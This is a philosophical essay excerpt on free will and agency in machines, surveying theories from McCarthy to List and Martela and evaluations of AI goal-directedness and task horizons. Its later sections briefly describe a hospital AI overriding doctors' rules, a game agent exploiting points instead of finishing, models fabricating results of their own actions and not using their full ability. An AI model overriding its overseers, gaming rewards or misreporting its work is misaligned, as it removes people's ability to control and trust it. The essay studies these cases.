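Van Inwagen and his critics could not agree about what "can" means. McCarthy (2000) tried to define it for a deterministic machine. He imagines several simple machines that send each other signals. To find out what one of them can do, we replace its outgoing signals with our own. The machine can bring about a result if some series of these signals would bring it about.

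In McCarthy's example, one machine keeps a running total, which starts at 0 and never falls. A second machine begins by sending it a 2, so the total goes from 0 to 2 and is never 1. If we cut the wire and sent a 1 instead, the total would become 1. He concludes that the second machine can bring the total to 1, but won't. A third machine can't, because whatever it sends, the second machine's signal has already taken the total past 1.

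What a person can do depends on where we cut. If we cut at a man's joints and control their movements, he can jump over a building. If we cut at the nerves that supply his muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. The man with a phobia of red sweets can touch one if we cut at his nerves. He can't if we cut further in, where he makes decisions, provided his fear blocks those decisions after that point. McCarthy thinks that several of these senses of "can" are useful and that we shouldn't look for a single best one, so his account makes the disagreement about "can" more precise without ending it.

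He does show that freedom can vary without any change in physics. East Germany, he says, denied its citizens choices, but not the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics. In the 2005 paper he suggests that one situation is at least as free as another if a person in it can achieve, with a single action, any result that a single action could achieve in the other. For example, someone who drives to work instead of cycling can shop on the way home. He admits that people sometimes want fewer choices, as when they make a promise, and that he can't yet say formally when.

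### A goal of being independent

In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, the physicist Mark Hadley treats independence as a goal. He starts with an agent that weighs several aims, such as a guest deciding whether to take a second biscuit. Hunger counts in favour, and dinner in two hours counts against. He then adds a desire for independence, which the agent satisfies by responding to challenges to do otherwise.

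Suppose taking a biscuit scores 5 for a guest and leaving it scores 3, so he normally takes it. Someone asks, "Did you have to take that?" The challenge adds 3 points to the unusual choice, so leaving the biscuit now scores 6, and the guest leaves it. The process is deterministic, but the guest has shown that he could do otherwise. If he can also challenge himself and remember the results, he will come to believe that his actions are not fixed in advance.

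Hadley proposes a similar test. Suppose a figure in a spacesuit steps out of a rocket, and we want to know if it is an automaton. We challenge it to do something rare that has no apparent benefit for it, such as going close to a fire. If such challenges change its behaviour, Hadley would say that it has free will in the everyday sense.

Hadley's test is too easy because a machine with the single rule "when challenged, do the opposite" would pass it. It is also too hard, since a sensible adult who never accepts a dare would look like an automaton. Hadley uses the test to explain superstition. People who ask a volcano to stop erupting, and then see it stop, are in effect running the test and drawing the wrong conclusion from a coincidence.

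A more basic problem is that such an agent is easy to steer. Anyone can get the guest to leave the biscuit by challenging him to. Each challenge is an outside signal that changes what he does, so the goal Hadley calls independence makes him more dependent on his environment by Krakauer and colleagues' measure. This objection doesn't apply to challenges he generates himself, but then "he could do otherwise" means only that he would act differently if the challenge were different, which is the conditional analysis again. Hadley thinks this is all that ordinary people mean by the phrase.

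### Adding a random choice

Sanchis objects to two-stage models such as McCarthy's because they give free will to chess programs. His own model has three stages. In his example, an agent that has to travel a few kilometres takes the car if it is raining, cycles if the sky is grey, and walks if the weather is fine. After the agent has chosen, a switch may interrupt it for reasons it may not know. If so, it picks at random among the three means of travel and staying where it is.

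Sanchis argues that without the random stage, the agent would be like a program for accounting or booking flights, and that without the predictable stage, it would behave erratically. He adds that without the switch, the later stage would always override the earlier one. He believes humans are the only living things that decide this way.

But random choice gives the agent no more control. Suppose the journey is to a job interview. If the switch interrupts, the agent has a one in four chance of staying at home. It didn't decide to trigger the switch or choose the random outcome. If it does stay at home, nothing it wants or believes explains why, although its reasons could have influenced its original choice to walk.

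A fourth system ignores both its own state and its environment and tosses a new coin at every step. Like the unchanging system, it scores 0 for dependence. It also scores 0 on both measures of self-determination, because its present state doesn't help predict its next one. So randomness can make a system independent of its environment without giving it any influence over what it does next.

Hadley points out that a Geiger counter combines a truly random input, radioactive decay, with a simple processor that follows a rule for responding to it, yet nobody has suggested that a Geiger counter has free will. A machine can also be unpredictable without true randomness. He describes a fairground automaton that either drinks its tea or leaves it, depending on hidden cogs. Ten cogs with ten different gear ratios would give it ten billion internal states, so a spectator could not predict it, although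 an engineer who saw the cogs could. This undermines Krausová and Hazan's reason for recommending a quantum random-number generator, because clockwork would be enough if they want a machine that people can't predict.

### Freedom as entropy

Rehn (2021), in *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also rejects randomness as a kind of freedom worth having, because nobody controls a random event. He proposes to measure something else, which he calls "value freedom". It depends on how an agent values its options. If $Q(a)$ is the value that the agent expects from action $a$, Rehn converts the values into probabilities and takes their entropy, the same measure of uncertainty as before:

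$$P(a_i) = \frac{e^{Q(a_i)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(a_j)}}, \qquad H = -\sum_i P(a_i)\log_2 P(a_i)$$

The agent may always pick the option with the highest value rather than choose at random. The probabilities then show only how close the other options' values were to the highest.

Rehn compares two situations. In the first, you are sitting on a lawn, and someone says in a friendly way that you may raise your left arm if you like. Raising it and not raising it are equally good, so each has a probability of one half, and your value freedom is 1 bit. In the second, you are at the edge of a cliff, and someone threatens to push you off unless you raise your arm. If your values make the probability of raising it 99 per cent, your value freedom is only about 0.08 bits.

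This is the only model so far in which a threat reduces freedom, so it captures part of what *uncoerced* means. It also implies that a large enough bribe reduces freedom. Rehn accepts this and thinks political liberty should include freedom from excessive rewards as well as from punishment.

Value freedom depends on the scale used to score the options. The driver who valued route B at 1 and route A at −1.5 after the traffic jam has a value freedom of about 0.39 bits. If she had scored every trip on a scale ten times as large, her values would be 10 and −15 and her value freedom would be practically zero, even though she would have the same preference and take the same road. Rehn mentions this problem in a footnote but does not pursue it.

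Rehn discusses several other objections himself. Two actions with exactly the same result count as two options, so an agent choosing between two doors into the same room would have 1 bit of freedom. A weak chess program can score as high as a strong one, and a drunk person as high as a sober one. Rehn therefore says that when we judge freedom in everyday life, we also consider how different the outcomes are, how well the agent can evaluate them, and how free its earlier choices were. He uses the last of these to answer the objection that people often feel free when they know what they want. A diner who has settled on meatballs is annoyed when the waiter recommends herring, but he remembers that he was open to anything when he first read the menu.

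That reply works for choices about meatballs, but not for choices that rest on convictions. A woman who could never bring herself to torture anyone has almost no value freedom when somebody invites her to do it, and may never have had any. Yet her refusal comes from values she would stand by, and it is hard to think of a choice that is more her own. Someone facing two equally terrible options gets the maximum score. Rehn suggests that we call such a person unfree because we imagine a third, harmless option. His formula seems to measure indifference between options, which is a poor guide to control.

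Rehn's explanation of why people believe in free will is more convincing. When a reward comes long after the actions that led to it, an agent has to work out which of them mattered. A Wall Street investor who judges causes by timing alone might blame the tie he put on this morning for an overnight crash. To do better, he has to imagine having acted differently while everything else stayed the same. Rehn thinks people mistake this useful fiction for a real ability to act independently of causes.

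### Agents and devices

All these models tell us how an agent is supposed to work inside, but we often have only its behaviour to go on. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether a system is better described in terms of a goal or as a mechanism. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls explaining a system by its beliefs and goals the "intentional stance". In their mathematics, a device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent is something that optimises a function. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

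$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour})}$$

For example, suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a dot moving round a grid is an agent. If the goal-based descriptions give its path a probability of 8 in 1,000, and the mechanical ones 2 in 1,000, the probability that it is an agent rises to 80 per cent. Orseau and colleagues demonstrated the method on an object moving through a toy grid world.

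The answer depends on the probabilities we start with, and Orseau and colleagues call the result subjective. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that the method also relies on Dennett's view that, roughly, whether something is a goal-directed agent depends only on how well that description fits it. The paper notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only on small grids, and its own method examines a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. A test of behaviour alone cannot distinguish McCarthy's two noughts-and-crosses programs, because they make the same moves.

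The test measures goal direction but not independence, so a guided missile would presumably look more like an agent than a device, no matter who chose its target.

### A profile of autonomy

A recent proposal tries to measure the independence of AI agents from the people who supervise them. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, describe an agent by four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

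| Kind of autonomy | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | 1 minus the share of the uncertainty in the agent's beliefs that the supervisor's beliefs account for |
| Executive | The probability that the agent does something outside the set of actions the supervisor would approve |
| Evaluative | The distance between the agent's goals and the supervisor's, as a fraction of the largest possible distance |
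| Social | Messages to other agents that it starts itself, divided by all such messages plus one |

One of their examples is a hospital system that reallocates ventilators and overrides the doctors' rules. If its beliefs about the patients contain 2 bits of uncertainty and share half a bit of information with the doctors' beliefs, its epistemic autonomy is 0.75. If one in five of its actions is outside what the doctors would approve, its executive autonomy is 0.2. If it sends six messages unprompted and three on instruction, its social autonomy is 6 divided by 10, or 0.6.

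Tibebu and Shemtaga use the profile to prove a theorem about responsibility. For each AI agent, they multiply executive autonomy by epistemic autonomy. They show that when humans and AI agents influence each other in a loop, there are some outcomes that no member of the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 minus the lowest of these products. They also assume that nobody's share of responsibility should exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, and that the shares must add up to 1. In a loop of one human and one AI agent with a product of 0.6, each can bear at most 0.4, so at least 0.2 of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The ventilator system above has a product of only 0.15, so the problem wouldn't arise for it. The accompanying calculations used 3,000 artificial groups, not real hospitals or companies.

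A profile of four numbers is better than a single score, because an agent can act without approval and still share its supervisor's goals. But mutual information doesn't show who influenced whom. If the doctor and the system read the same test results and reach the same conclusion, the system's epistemic autonomy falls, even though neither relied on the other. A system with random beliefs would get the highest possible score.

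Executive autonomy also has two meanings in the theory. The definition counts unapproved actions, but the theorem assumes that the same number is the weight of the agent's own policy when it is mixed with a policy that follows the human. An agent that made every decision itself, but always chose actions the human approved of, would score 0 in the first sense and 1 in the second.

Even if those problems were solved, the profile would measure independence from only one person. If a criminal took control of the ventilator system, the system's beliefs, actions and goals could all move away from the doctor's, and its scores would rise even though it was doing what the criminal wanted.

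## The argument that learning machines can have free will

Instead of measuring an agent's distance from a supervisor, Christian List looks for free will in how a system produces its own actions. He gives three conditions, and holds that whatever meets them all has free will, whether it is a person, an animal or a machine:

- *Intentional agency*: it acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
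- *Alternative possibilities*: there is more than one course of action it could take.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does.

List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. A machine could have both without feeling anything. List treats consciousness as a separate matter, since we can imagine a being that makes choices but experiences nothing, and another that has experiences but never chooses.

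List judges whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it as an agent that chooses and controls what it does. This adapts Dennett's intentional stance, but List treats the success of such an explanation only as evidence of agency, while Dennett sometimes treats it as all there is to being an agent. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move, but gravity would exist even if nobody used it to explain anything. List's 2024 draft required the agent view to be "explanatorily indispensable", a stricter test that fewer machines are likely to pass.

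List argues that when we explain something as an agent, we already assume it has alternatives. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, evaluated them by her preferences, and picked one on that basis. Without the first assumption, there would be no choice to explain. But an explanation can rest on a useful fiction, and Rehn thinks we rely on one when we imagine having acted differently. So List also has to show how a computer could really have alternatives.

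### Which cause makes the difference

Causal control is the easiest condition to state exactly. Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. On List's account, her intention is the difference-making cause if two statements about what would have happened are true:

1. If she had not had the intention, she would not have raised her arm.
2. If she had had the intention in other, similar circumstances, she would also have raised it.

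The exact state of her brain usually fails the first test. If her neurons had not been in that state, they would probably have been in a slightly different one that also amounted to an intention to vote yes, and her arm would still have gone up. The intention therefore explains the movement better than the exact state does, even though the intention consists only of activity in her neurons.

The same test works for machines. If we change the route planner's destination from home to the office, the car turns right instead of left. If we keep the same destination but move it to another part of the computer's memory, the car still turns left. So the direction the car turns depends on the destination, not on where the computer stores it.

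However, an implanted goal passes this test as easily as any other. The driver whose hidden implant makes her want to see the sea takes the coast road because of that wish, and would not take it otherwise. The driver with a gun at her back also acts intentionally, in order to stay alive. List's conditions exclude sleepwalkers and people who act under compulsion, but they don't by themselves rule out coercion or manipulation, because they describe a capacity for choice that a person can still have while someone else is abusing it.

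### A fork in a deterministic program

An ordinary program in a given state always moves to the same next state, so it never seems to have more than one option. List replies that whether it has more than one depends on how finely we describe the program.

Suppose the route planner finds two equally fast roads home and breaks the tie by checking whether the last digit of its clock is even or odd. We can label the computer's complete state 1 if the digit is even and 2 if it is odd.

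| Complete state | Next complete state | Coarse description | Next coarse description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | At the junction, two equally fast roads | On road A |
| 2 | 4 | At the junction, two equally fast roads | On road B |

State 1 always leads to 3, and state 2 always leads to 4, so the program is deterministic. But a description of the planner's goal and its information about the roads leaves out the clock, so 1 and 2 become a single state with two possible successors. List argues that economics, history and everyday talk describe people at this coarser level, and that free will requires alternatives only at that level.

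The other road is open in the sense that the coarse state has two successors, which is true whether or not anyone has read the clock. An engineer who read it would know which road comes next and would still agree, just as a physicist who tracked every molecule in a room would agree that many arrangements of them have the same temperature.

But it is a truth about a kind of state. On any particular evening, the computer is in either state 1 or state 2, and only one road can follow. Van Inwagen asked whether his judge could have raised his hand on one occasion, given his actual past, and we can't answer that from the coarse description. Incompatibilists therefore have little reason to accept this as the openness they have in mind. List has called his position "compatibilist libertarianism", but Kokko (2025) points out in *Free Will, Reasons-Responsiveness and Artificial Intelligence* that it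 isn't libertarianism in the usual philosophical sense.

This kind of openness is also very common. A coin that we describe only as "in the air" has two possible next states, heads or tails, and nobody thinks the coin chooses between them. So the second condition can matter only in combination with the other two.

### Options that are open and reasons that settle them

Combining the conditions creates another difficulty. Suppose the driver wants to get home quickly and believes that road A has a traffic jam and road B is clear. If her choice is free only when her beliefs and goals leave both roads open, she might still take road A, and nothing she believes or wants would explain why. Causal control would then be in doubt, because the same beliefs and goals would not reliably produce the same turn. Kokko objects that, on this view, seeing very good reasons for an option could never guarantee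 that a free agent takes it.

Martin Luther is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to recant his criticism of the Catholic Church. Dennett takes this as a free act without an alternative. List replies that Luther was able to recant, but not without abandoning his values. In an earlier paper, List and Wlodek Rabinowicz also argued that an agent acts freely only when it takes an option it endorses. Kokko finds List's account odd because, if Luther's choice was open in the required sense, he might have recanted despite all his convictions, and so he merely happened to perform his free act.

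Kokko proposes separating the options from the procedure that selects one. The options stay open, but the "choice function" is deterministic, and if the agent's reasons favour a single best option, it selects that one. Both roads are open to the driver in the sense that she would take whichever she had better reason to take.

List may need this repair more than he realises. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, and he says that his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, although the choice is still up to him. But if his preferences were enough to predict the order every time, a description that included them would have only one successor. To allow more than one, we have to describe the options without the preferences. The result is very like Fischer and Ravizza's test of whether an agent would act differently if the reasons were different.

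Kokko accepts that his theory is about reasons-responsiveness, but he treats this as a matter of degree and takes it to mean responding to all of one's reasons together. He takes the idea partly from the philosopher Mary Midgley. People have strong, brief impulses as well as weaker, lasting interests, and someone who threw a punch whenever she felt angry would damage most of what she cared about. An addict's craving restricts his freedom because it overrides his reasons as a whole, whereas Luther's conviction was a judgment based on all his reasons. This explains rather well how both could say "I can do no other" when only the addict is unfree.

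The argument also changes how we should describe some failures of learning machines. A program that is learning a computer game may discover that it can collect points by moving back and forth on the spot, and never try to reach the end. Unlike an addict, it has no other interests for the points to override. Kokko regards it as only partly an agent. He suspects that engineers can't build a truly intelligent machine unless it can weigh many goals flexibly, and this ability might help it understand what people want from it.

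Kokko's own example shows why this doesn't follow. An agent has to reach a flag in the middle of a field, going round any wall in its way and finding a way to open any locked door. Then it comes across someone lying badly injured. Getting past the wall and the door requires flexibility about means, but stopping to help requires a second goal that can outweigh the first. A machine could be extremely good at getting past obstacles and never stop to help. Kokko concedes that his argument doesn't rule out an AI that intentionally acts against people.

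### Voyager and an imaginary drone

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, goes further than List. According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, news about large language models led him to think that they already fulfil the three conditions. In a 2025 paper he applies the conditions to two examples. Voyager, an agent built on a language model, plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. "Spitenik" is an imaginary assassin drone with the abilities of present-day unmanned aircraft. Martela argues that the only workable way to explain either one's behaviour is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

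Suppose Voyager is heading for some iron and comes to a lake. If we assume its goal is to get the iron, we can predict that it will go round the lake or find a way across. Trying to predict this from the billions of numbers in its language model would be hopeless. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* quotes Martela as saying that we "need to assume" free will in the latest AI agents to understand and predict them.

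Voyager is better evidence for this than the drone, Spitenik, which is hypothetical. Martela stipulated that Spitenik pursues its target flexibly, so the example can illustrate what the conditions mean but can't show that any machine meets them.

List agrees with much of this but does not claim that current systems have free will. He also rejects Martela's distinction between "functional" and "physical" free will because it makes the functional kind sound second-rate. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, and there is no physical kind. Still, the word "functional" helps make clear that Martela isn't claiming Voyager could have acted differently with exactly the same past.

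### Thermostats and chess programs

List argues that we should attribute free will to a system only if viewing it as an agent explains it clearly better than the alternatives do. If it were enough that we *can* describe something in terms of beliefs and goals, thermostats would have free will, because we can say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, wants it to be 20 degrees and chooses to turn on the heating. But a mechanical description of a thermostat is simple and leaves nothing out. List says the same about a chess program, which we could describe as a rule that maps each board position to the next.

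This works well for the thermostat but less well for chess, because nobody could write out such a rule position by position. A shorter rule is that the program makes whichever move its scoring function rates highest, but List admits in a footnote that someone who needs the scoring function to state the rule may not have eliminated choice. Human players also predict chess programs by asking what a strong player who wanted to win would do. McCarthy said that chess programs have a simple kind of free will. List could say so too, because he allows that agency can be richer or narrower and that judgements of free will may come in degrees.

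List adds that an AI system might qualify if it is so complex that explaining it without treating it as an agent is not feasible in practice. But what is feasible depends on who is explaining. If researchers learned to follow every step inside a language model, it would be strange to conclude that they had deprived it of free will. List can answer that only our evidence would have changed, since he doesn't define agency by how we explain it. But then complexity should not count as evidence either. The weather is also too complex to follow in detail, and treating it as an agent doesn't help us predict it. The case for Voyager has to rest on how well we can predict its behavior by treating it as an agent.

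### Prompts and surprises

The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that these machines don't act on their own. A self-driving car doesn't move until someone gives it a destination, and many language models produce text only in response to a user. Nyholm would call this a collaboration in which humans initiate, supervise and manage the machine's agency. List compares such a machine to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year but real for the rest. He also thinks we could describe a military drone as taking initiatives if it watched a coastline for a long period and responded to threats that nobody had defined in advance.

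Being *unprompted* is a poor test of free will, since a timer could start the car. These replies deal with the starting signal but are less effective against the rest of Nyholm's description. People who supervise a machine can stop it, and people who manage it can give it a different task. The drone has a long assignment, but someone else chose it. This part of his objection is about whose goals the machine is pursuing.

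Krausová and Hazan argue that free will requires unpredictability. In their view, a deterministic system can only build new rules on the ones it already has, so it can never gain an original understanding. They think this might keep it from acquiring wisdom, which they define as "knowledge how to use knowledge". List's example of a predictable restaurant order is a good reply to the claim that free choices must be hard to foresee. Individuality doesn't seem to need randomness either, since the two drivers who learned from their trips became different without it.

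### Whether a language model believes anything

Another objection is that language models may not meet the first condition. A model may answer the same question differently depending on who asks it and how it is worded. Some critics describe such systems as "stochastic parrots", which produce statistically likely words without any view of the world. If they are right, a language model has no stable beliefs that could explain what it does.

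List relies here on Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict text might still form beliefs, because an accurate map of the world helps with prediction. They consider whether such systems do so largely an empirical question. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found representations of space and time in language models, and these stayed much the same when they varied the prompt. Some individual artificial neurons reliably encoded coordinates. The theorem by Richens and colleagues about agents with long chains of goals also supports Levinstein and Herrmann's argument.

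This is fairly good evidence for the belief half of intentional agency, but it is little evidence about goals. A system could accurately represent where every city is and still pursue whatever goal the latest prompt specified.

Part of the inconsistency may come from miscounting agents. List says that free will would belong to the choosing system that the hardware and software together implement, just as it belongs to a person rather than her brain. One language model can serve many users at once under different instructions. Two conversations that contradict each other might then be two short-lived agents that disagree, rather than one inconsistent agent.

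### A history of its own

The philosopher Maud van Lier and the physicist Gorka Muñoz-Gil propose a model of what would make one of these machines an individual. They ask when a machine is an agent, which they define as a system that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the sofa, but not whether it sheds hair. A Mars rover does impressive things by itself, but whether and how it explores is up to people on Earth. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier uses the same definition to reply to Luciano Floridi, who had described models like ChatGPT as agents without intelligence.

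According to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024), three factors always limit what can be up to an agent: its *accessible history* (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its *adaptive repertoire* (the ways it can act on its surroundings, which it can add to), and its *external environment*. These factors influence the agent's actions and goals, which change the factors in return. On this view, as on Manzotti's, an agent's autonomy doesn't shrink just because its surroundings have shaped it.

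They say that every self-driven system starts with goals given to it by a designer or, figuratively, by nature. An agent can develop further goals later. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned from others to crack open food with a stone may begin trying to crack open all sorts of other objects.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil borrow the philosopher Edmund Husserl's phrase "indeterminate determinability" to describe behavior that is only partly predictable. For example, people who live with a cat that likes pushing things off tables learn to put their mugs away, but they can't predict what it will do on a given evening. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say this uncertainty remains because we can't know everything an individual has experienced. It therefore comes partly from the observer's ignorance, and they take no position on whether agents are truly free.

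They apply the model to a small simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, where ChatGPT controlled the inhabitants. Each character began with a paragraph about its personality, job and relationships. The program kept a record of what happened to the character, condensed it into reflections such as "I like music", and used it to plan each day. The researchers told one character, Isabella, to hold a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, and three of them invited more people. Some accepted and changed their plans, while others declined.

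Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one could make a case that these characters are genuine agents within their simulation, although Park and colleagues disclaim this. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil contrast the characters with Coscientist, a system that uses GPT-4 to plan and run real chemistry experiments. Coscientist can search the web, read manuals, write code and operate laboratory equipment, but it can't add to these four tools, and it keeps no memory of an experiment after it ends. They concluded in 2024 that no language model was yet an agent in the full sense. They thought a system with a lasting memory like the characters' and an expandable set of tools could be one, and that such a system might appear soon.

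Goals can have different origins even within one simulation. The researchers wrote the goal of holding the party into Isabella's instructions, and she had no say in it. Whether her guests accepted their invitations depended on their own plans and histories. Users could also add directly to a character's instructions by addressing it as its "inner voice".

### Bodies and borrowed goals

Farnsworth would deny that a character in such a town has a self that could choose, because its parts don't maintain one another the way a living body's parts do. Farnsworth also requires a free agent to generate its options from a model of itself, though consciousness does not seem necessary.

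List considers conditions like these too demanding. He quotes Dennett's remark that a human being is an assemblage of about a hundred trillion mindless mechanical cells, so mechanical parts can't rule out free will. That is a good answer to someone who objects to machinery as such, but Farnsworth is interested in how the parts depend on each other. It is more relevant that a self-maintaining body gives an organism goals that nobody assigned to it, such as finding food. But such a body doesn't obviously help the organism choose between two ways of finding food. A robot that repaired itself but otherwise followed a fixed list of orders would be more like an organism than Voyager is, but no freer.

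Nyholm's and Farnsworth's objections both lead to the question of where a machine's goals come from. Two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran raise it against List in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argue that his three conditions describe only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly without constant human help. Following Kane, they say that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends, and that a goal developers wrote into a system doesn't originate in the system, however cleverly the system pursues it. An agent has what they call strong free will only if it can revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values. Moral responsibility, their third level, also requires sensitivity to norms. They place all current AI systems at the first level, functional autonomy.

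Some of their criticism misreads List. He says beliefs and goals can be the real difference-making causes of an action, but they accuse him of treating descriptions in those terms as convenient summaries that cause nothing. He also separates free will from consciousness, but they say he equates it with a kind of consciousness. They also worry that companies will escape blame by saying "the system decided, not us". That is a reason to be careful with the phrase "free will", but it isn't evidence about what machines can do. List's account gives companies no such excuse, because he thinks moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. The great apes plausibly have free will without that capacity. The worry applies more to Martela, since Aalto University reports his view that responsibility may move from developers to the AI agent itself.

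The demand for an ultimate source is harder to dismiss, but it applies to people too, and Strawson's regress suggests that nobody could meet it. Samuel Michaelides, who presented a version of the regress at the same 2025 conference as Kokko, concludes that determinism and indeterminism may both be irrelevant to free will, and suggests that this conclusion could extend to an advanced AI. Another contributor, Devanesan, argues that a person can control an action even if its ultimate cause lies outside her. List makes a similar point about companies, which can look like puppets controlled by outsiders. He cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who replies that once we understand how companies work, we can see that they act for reasons of their own.

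The ability to revise one's ultimate goals is a more useful requirement, because people can meet it at least in part, as the woman who learned to value speed less did. A route planner can't revise its ultimate goal. The *Pragmatist Approach* adds that such revision takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. Its reason is that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing, but this is more an assumption than an argument. A system with several goals could give one up because it kept damaging the others, and that would be a revision for reasons in Kokko's sense even if the system felt nothing.

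### Training and upbringing

The phrase "developer-coded goal" fits a route planner better than a language model. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a text, then train it further to give answers that people judge to be good. They don't type in a goal the way one types an address into a route planner, and the result can surprise them, as the program that moved back and forth for points presumably surprised its designers. But a goal doesn't become the machine's own just because nobody intended it, since Pereboom's Plum seemed no freer when the machine manipulating him had no designer.

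Training resembles an upbringing in some ways. Parents also reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, and they pass on values before their child is able to judge them. Martela speaks of "parenting" AI and points out that developers pass on their own moral convictions in doing so. Under Mele's condition, the first stage of training would not be manipulation, because there is no earlier judgement for it to bypass. The same is true of a child's first lessons, and of the community training that made Plum selfish in Pereboom's third case.

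The comparison weakens as the child grows up. A teenager who hears that lying is wrong can ask why and reject the answer. Training changes a network's numbers directly, whether or not the system could give reasons for or against the change. Developers who retrain a system that can already weigh reasons act more like the psychologists who replaced Beth's values with Ann's. They can also retrain it again whenever they like, whereas parents usually lose this kind of control.

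Prompts are harder to classify. Someone who secretly adds a line to an agent's standing instructions just before it makes a decision is doing something close to what the neuroscientists do to Plum when they press their button in Pereboom's first case. But an instruction is also text that the system can take into account along with everything else. If the system can compare the instruction with its other goals, and sometimes refuse, the instruction affects it much as Isabella's invitation affected her guests.

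## Tests of how independent current AI agents are

Researchers can test whether an AI agent weighs an instruction against its other goals and sometimes refuses. They usually give a language model a goal, or let it state an answer, and then see what makes it drop the goal or change the answer. Most of these tests measure goal direction or resistance to outside influence. None can show that a choice was uncaused, but List's three conditions don't require that. The results date quickly, and developers have already replaced the models tested in early 2025.

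### Whether a model does its best

A driver may miss the fastest road home because she can't read a map or because she can't be bothered to look at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these two kinds of failure. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has toward the goal it has been given:

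$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

Here $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the average result of choosing at random, and $R_c$ is the best result that a model with the same abilities could get. A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, even if those abilities are poor.

In one task, the model has to build the highest tower it can by stacking two blocks, chosen from up to five that are each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but every measurement is slightly off. Towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm. If a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but its towers average 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over random choice, so its score is 0.75. To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately, for example by asking it only to estimate the height of one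 block.

Most of the eight models tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but it went ahead without doing so and built a worse tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little.

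The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the score seems to reflect something fairly stable about each model. But a low score may not mean that a model pursues goals weakly. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal instead. The test measures only how models pursue the goal in the prompt. It also leaves out the reasoning models of the time, which often made up the results of their own actions.

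### How long a task an agent can finish

An agent that does well on short tasks can still fail on long ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with the "50% time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the agent runs. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

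By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the figure is a lower bound. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

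The November update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result matters more for independence than the exact number of hours, because designing an evaluation involves deciding what is worth finding out, which is closer to choosing a goal than to reaching one.

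Time horizons are also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than those forecasts implied. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is less clear-cut.

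A long horizon is good evidence that an agent can adjust its means over many steps. It also suggests, by the theorem of Richens and colleagues, that the agent has a usable model of its surroundings. But somebody else sets every task in the suite, so an agent could score well without ever choosing a goal of its own.

### Keeping an assigned goal

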